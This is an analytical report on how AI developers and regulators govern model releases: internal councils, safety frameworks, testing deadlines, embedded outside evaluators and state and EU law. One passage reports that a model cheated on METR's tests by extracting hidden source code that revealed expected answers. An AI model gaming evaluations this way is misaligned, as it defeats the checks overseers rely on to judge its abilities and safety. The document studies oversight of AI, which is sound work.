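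The trust can also speak publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with the trust's commentary on the company's progress. There is no well-known case of the trust blocking or delaying a release, but the public record would not show whether it had quietly persuaded executives to wait.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of the company's misalignment assessment. Claude can read a long document quickly and has no career to protect, so it may notice gaps that tired employees miss. But the assessment is about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted, and Claude is one of them, so its review is at most a useful extra check.

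Anthropic also clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require it. Any company has that freedom, and stating it gives no power to a reviewer who thinks the company should pause but has failed to persuade the chief executive.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

In the frameworks they published in 2025, the other four developers also left release decisions largely to their own people. California has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026, so the details may have changed.

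Google DeepMind had the strictest rule about evidence. Once a model reached one of the company's capability thresholds, the company had to write a safety case, and it could make the model generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had judged the case adequate. The bodies it named in February 2025 included its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and its Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led responsibility work.

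A council has some advantages over a single executive, because several people must hear the evidence and a member with doubts may find an ally. But these councils were internal, and senior executives ran them. The rule also gave the decision to whichever body was "appropriate", so outsiders could not tell in advance which body would have to refuse a release. None of the councils is widely known to have blocked a model.

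Meta's framework relied on a leadership team to approve releases. Meta would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out one of several catastrophic scenarios, and it would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one. A model's rating therefore depended on what else was available. If a rival released a similar model first, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable the scenario. OpenAI, by contrast, has to announce when it lowers its requirements because of a competitor.

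Microsoft gave the release decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance, or their delegates. It promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate. The same executives would judge whether the mitigation was sufficient, so if they judged leniently, the company could keep its promise for years without pausing.

xAI's framework of August 2025 had the clearest pass marks. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests that it was supposed to refuse, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with the scores could check whether a model had passed. But a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would have met the second standard, so clarity alone did not make it a strict one.

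xAI's framework sets clear numbers, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades by outside experts, still failed the company, along with DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. The grades cover safety in general, so they are not evidence about who makes xAI's decisions.

### Who can move the pass mark

The executive who approves OpenAI's launches also approves changes to the older framework. The head of safety systems, the general counsel and several other officials can propose changes to the newer one, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. OpenAI promises to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them.

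OpenAI's 30-day deadline for publishing changes to material rules is long at the current pace of releases. The company released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. If it had changed a material rule on the day of that announcement, it could have launched the model under the new rule, published the change three days later, and still met the deadline. There is no sign that it did so. Publishing every change before applying it to a model would prevent this and take very little effort.

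A company in a hurry can benefit as much from a missing safety standard as from a weak one. OpenAI's 2025 rules did not specify safeguards for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not updated the rules when it gave Astra that rating. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the company improvised Astra's safeguards.

The complaint is largely fair, because OpenAI was writing the standard for a model that it already wanted to release. But an "improvised" standard can still be adequate. OpenAI did pause work that failed to meet its new security requirements, and safeguards designed for a real model may suit it better than ones written two years earlier. The group also points out that the framework had gone 17 months without an update. This doesn't prove a breach, since OpenAI promised only to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it.

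Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. For most revisions, Anthropic also publishes a marked-up copy showing what it changed. These copies make it much easier to notice a small change in a footnote, such as the exemption for insiders added eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4, though they don't prevent such changes.

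The main evidence for having someone else write the criterion is the experiment with executives, which is moderate evidence at best, though it fits common sense. None of the developers gives an outsider control of its criteria. Anthropic comes closest if its board still has to approve changes, particularly once the trust has chosen most of the directors.

### Whether reviewers must find danger first

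OpenAI's framework shifts the burden of proof partway through a review. At first, testing has to produce evidence that a model is dangerous, and without that evidence the advisory group can recommend taking no further action. Once the group decides that a model has crossed a threshold, the company must show that its safeguards are sufficient.

Schedule pressure does the most damage in the first stage, because if a rushed test finds nothing, nobody has to show that the model is safe. In the second stage, a lack of time should hinder the launch, because the safeguards report will be incomplete. A company that wants to release quickly therefore has more to gain from weak testing than from a weak safety argument.

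OpenAI has often corrected for this by treating models it was unsure about as if they had crossed a threshold. It also treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may discover better methods later. But OpenAI says it gave the precautionary ratings "out of an abundance of caution", which doesn't commit it to doing so every time. It would be simple to write a firm rule that a model counts as having crossed a threshold unless the advisory group can rule that out.

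In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that reaching it was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Its policy at the time required a written case about the risk of misaligned behaviour only for models past the threshold. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The uncertain judgement about the threshold therefore mattered less, because Anthropic had to produce the evidence either way.

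The current policy requires less at the highest thresholds, where it only recommends a strong argument for safety. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether one is adequate. Until they do, a company that sincerely believes its model is safe can judge its own argument to be strong.

The evidence that the burden of proof matters comes from the Challenger and Columbia investigations. These examples are vivid but few, and nobody has tested the idea on AI releases. Google DeepMind's 2025 rule came nearest to putting the burden on the developer, although it too applied only after a model had reached a threshold. The safety documentation OpenAI has proposed for training runs would apply regardless of a model's test scores, but the company is still writing the framework for it.

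### No guaranteed time for testing

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' frameworks and lists the timing and frequency of tests among the subjects they share. A policy might require tests during training, before release or after it. Such a rule ensures that testing takes place but doesn't set how long it must last, so a team can satisfy it in an afternoon.

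OpenAI's frameworks set no minimum review time. The advisory group can effectively ask for more time by requesting deeper studies, but leadership can refuse. The older framework also has a "fast track" for urgent reviews, meant for emergencies such as a sudden discovery that a model is less safe than the company believed, not for speeding up launches. OpenAI made no similar provision for reviews that need more time.

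Under one of OpenAI's rules, staff start working on safeguards before the formal finding if a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Many safeguards can also carry over from earlier releases. Both practices leave less work for the final week, and executives probably prefer them to a compulsory wait.

Anthropic has reported a small case of putting better tests ahead of a deadline. In 2024 it finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, and it wrote that the extra days had produced better work. The delay was one reason it adopted a longer evaluation cycle that October. Anthropic's review of its own compliance also found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. Anthropic thought it unlikely that these tests had seriously understated the models' abilities.

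The deadline in that case came from Anthropic's own safety policy, and nobody outside the company was waiting for a product. Missing a launch date would have been much harder. The episode shows that a safety rule can itself create schedule pressure. A limit on the time between assessments encourages teams to finish quickly, while a minimum testing period would give them a reason to use all the time available.

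The best evidence on this point comes from research on drug approvals, which supports protecting reviewers from a deadline. No study has tested a guaranteed minimum review period, and none of the rules described here comes close to providing one.

### Safety reports that came after the model

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It published a model card, a short document describing the model and its tests, on 16 April, after people had been using the model for 22 days.

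Google said the March release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model was generally available. The model card met that standard, since it came out before general availability in June. But the public, including criminals, could already use the experimental version. Google DeepMind's rule about safety cases also referred to general availability, so calling a release experimental could have postponed both the public document and the internal approval. Microsoft's chatbot test in India had raised the same problem.

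xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, and one of them called the omission reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and leads the Center for AI Safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, 42 days after the launch.

If Hendrycks was right, xAI had tested the model before the launch but hadn't published the results. That is much better than not testing. But for six weeks, neither xAI's customers nor anyone who might have found a mistake in the tests could tell whether xAI had done them. The critics worked for xAI's competitors, which gave them a reason to complain, but their factual point was correct.

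In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that the model was not a frontier model. This may have been a reasonable judgement, since OpenAI was selling more capable models. The decision also meant that OpenAI's own classification determined whether the public would see a separate safety report.

In all three cases the developer treated publication as if it could wait or wasn't required. The duty to publish therefore covered only what the company counted as a release. Outsiders can still use late documents to judge a model, but they can't use them to argue against launching it. Late publication also puts no pressure on testers to finish, so a company may discover while writing the documents that a test was never completed.

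OpenAI now comes nearest to requiring the evidence before a release. Its advisory group must receive the test results by then, and the newer framework says the company publishes the details at launch. There is little direct research on whether requiring evidence first improves decisions. The main argument for it is the practical one that a reviewer can refuse to approve a report that doesn't exist yet, and an executive can't easily describe the refusal as excessive caution.

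The newer framework also contains a small exception that could matter more as releases speed up. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, but not if it plans to release a more capable one in less than a month. This avoids updating a report that will soon be out of date. If the new release is delayed, the framework doesn't specify when OpenAI must reconsider the old report, even though people are still using the old model.

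## Checks from outside the company

A late safety report matters less if someone outside the company has already seen the evidence. Outside specialists have tested AI models for years, but usually on the developer's terms and shortly before a launch. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some of these specialists work inside their companies. Developers also have legal duties when they release a model, and OpenAI has proposed safety checks that would apply to all developers.

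### METR's staff at Anthropic

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June show how limited the older arrangement was. METR (2026) worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account of the results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's measurement of the model's abilities therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. Testers who get a result like that need more time or access, both of which the developer controls.

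Tests of a nearly finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In September Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish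 its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it also decides which passages fall into them.

Anthropic's comparison of the evaluators to resident bank examiners is too generous, because an examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it is doing, while METR can only publish. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

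Outside evaluators can also depend financially on the company they evaluate. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Thiokol's reversal before the Challenger launch shows what can happen when reviewers depend on the organisation that wants to launch. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. The company plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

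### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR's social ties have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence, but better evidence had appeared since the model's release.

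The August report led to a more serious disagreement. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A twofold speedup was part of the company's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The private version, which METR had read, was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

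In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was defensible if its central estimate was correct, but it did not show how close that estimate was to two. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the true figure is equally likely to be anywhere within 0.3 of it, the true figure has a 45 percent chance of exceeding two. Anthropic had a reason to put the chance lower, since it thought its estimate was probably too high, but a reader of the public version could not have known that there was a serious chance.

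This is the best evidence that outside evaluators can add something. Only someone with both versions of the report could have noticed the difference, and an employee who noticed it might have felt awkward publishing it. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced the announcement, though the company had acknowledged a significant acceleration before the review came out.

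METR's findings also depended on evidence that the public can't examine. On the same day as the review, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had affected the report, and list important evidence it could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence would be particularly useful for other experts to see, because it had several plausible interpretations.

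Neither of METR's reviews could have delayed a release. The first appeared after Opus 4.6 was in use, and the second more than three months after the date of the models it assessed.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

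| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
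| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, and a public report on released models only |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says that OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

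Transluce's terms are unusually clear because it published them in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it.

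That restriction keeps the public from seeing the findings that would be most useful before a launch. A model is internal until OpenAI releases it, so Transluce could find a serious fault in November's newest model and have to wait until customers were using it before telling the public.

Critics argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told MPR News in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expected to deepen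 its relationships with them.

Access to employees matters especially in a release review. Test results might show that a model passed, but an employee could explain that the team had a day to run the last test, or had dropped a test that looked likely to fail. The public learned about GPT-4o's one-week schedule from staff.

None of these evaluators can stop a release at either company. They can warn the developer, publish what it allows and explain what they had to leave out. Transluce comes closest to influencing a decision, because it will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with it directly. The committee can halt a release, and independent information could make that power much more useful, but only if the findings arrive before the launch. Neither Transluce's six weeks nor Apollo's four months is tied to a release date.

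### What the law requires at release

Three sets of rules cover the release of frontier models, and two of them were in force in December 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act places its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply.

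| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Report due at release | Public, before or at deployment | Public, before or at deployment | Confidential, to the EU's AI Office by release |
| Change to a framework | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Much the same as California | Under the code, send it to the AI Office within five business days |
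| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Under the code, report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on severe risks | No section of its own | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

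California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. When the company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. xAI published its safety report for Grok 4 six weeks after launching the model in 2025, a delay that would break the law today. But the report can be short, with trade secrets redacted, and no official has to approve it.

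The whistleblower rules may help more with schedule pressure. California protects employees responsible for managing severe risks if they reasonably believe the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the Act. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must share the reports with directors and officers at least every quarter. A tester who thinks a week is too short could use this channel, but a quarterly summary might well reach the directors after the launch. It is unclear whether a rushed test alone would count as a specific danger.

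The EU code has a stricter standard for the release itself. Companies that sign it agree to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and in most cases to have independent outsiders evaluate it. They must give the AI Office a detailed report by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if they are acting in good faith and supply an interim report at once. The developer still judges whether the risks are acceptable, as in OpenAI's own framework.

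A developer may still change its framework shortly before a launch. California's 30-day limit leaves the same gap as OpenAI's own. A company could relax a rule on 1 June, release a model under it on 2 June, and publish the change and its justification as late as 1 July. This would not breach the duty to follow the framework, because the relaxed rule would already be in effect. Under the EU code, the company would have to tell the AI Office within five business days, which is much sooner but could still be after the launch, and the public might never find out.

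Making a framework legally binding also gives companies a reason to write it vaguely. A promise to test "as appropriate" is harder to break, and harder to prove broken, than a promise to spend at least four weeks testing each model. California's maximum fine is small enough to limit this effect, but that also makes it a weak deterrent. If delaying a model by a month would cost a company $50 million in sales, a $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision. A European fine of up to 3 percent of turnover could reach $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover.

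The bill that New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

Governments can still stop a model in some circumstances. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and fine it for refusing. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on a government order within days of releasing them. *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the government was concerned about jailbreaking, meaning tricks that defeat a model's safeguards, but Anthropic considered the risk minimal. Unlike evaluators' findings, the order was binding. But it came after the release, and if Anthropic was right about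 the risk, it was unnecessary.

### The same checks for every developer

Laws and evaluators can make it harder to skip a review, but a careful company may still lose customers to a hasty one. To address this, OpenAI proposed in late 2026 that developers agree on capability thresholds, according to ai-today.org. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate at one threshold before building more capable AI.

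This would reduce competitive pressure. Suppose company A reaches a threshold on 1 March, company B reaches it on 1 April, and adequate safeguards take two months to build. If only A waits, it resumes on 1 May, a month behind B. If both have to wait, A resumes on 1 May and B on 1 June, so A keeps its lead. A reviewer at A could then ask for two months without arguing that safety is worth falling behind.

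A would lose some of its lead if B copied its safeguards and finished them sooner. That would be good for everyone else, but the possibility gives A a reason to keep its methods secret. A might also be tempted to try to get the thresholds changed.

Even if developers agreed on the principle, they would still have to define most of the important details. For example, Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress currently involves a doubling, while OpenAI's Critical threshold involves a fivefold increase. If the shared threshold were a doubling, Anthropic would already have to demonstrate its safeguards, but a fivefold threshold might not affect any company for some time. Developers would also have to settle which safeguards are adequate, who judges them, and what happens to a company that fails or never joins. An agreement among American companies would not bind the Chinese developer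 DeepSeek.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. European regulators fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had turned a minimum standard into a maximum, and AI developers could do the same by agreeing that a certain level of safeguards was enough.

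The law can permit technical standards, particularly when an independent body writes them openly and companies remain free to exceed them. Companies take much less legal risk by agreeing on how to test a model than by agreeing on when to release it. A government could remove most of the legal difficulty by setting the thresholds itself, since companies would then be following a rule rather than making an agreement with each other.

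Any such rule also needs verification. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step for checking promises to slow down, and the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle confirm that a company had stopped at a threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field first needs much more published evidence. Cotra thinks that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. In Cotra's view, publishing more evidence would let rivals copy each other's safeguards and let outside scientists judge the evaluators as well as the companies.

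The objection is persuasive for misalignment, where a good score may only mean that training taught a model to do well on the test. It is weaker for some other safeguards, because an evaluator can check fairly easily whether a training run has an internet connection or how long testers had the final model. Developers could begin with shared rules about such things while researchers work on the harder measurements. But the redactions at Anthropic suggest that publishing enough evidence will be difficult, because information that helps outsiders judge a company's progress may also help its rivals catch up.

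Leading companies also benefit from rules they can already meet. A safety case that costs $20 million is a minor expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it could take up a fifth of a smaller competitor's $100 million budget. OpenAI has experience with the kind of documentation it proposes, and a standard based on its own methods would suit it better than one based on somebody else's.

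This is a reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but not a strong reason to reject them. Thresholds based on dangerous capabilities would mostly spare small companies, which rarely build the most capable models. A leading company could also lose from such rules, because it would reach each threshold first and have to work out what adequate safeguards look like. A standard that every leading company already meets would be more worrying, because it would relieve them of criticism without giving their reviewers more time.
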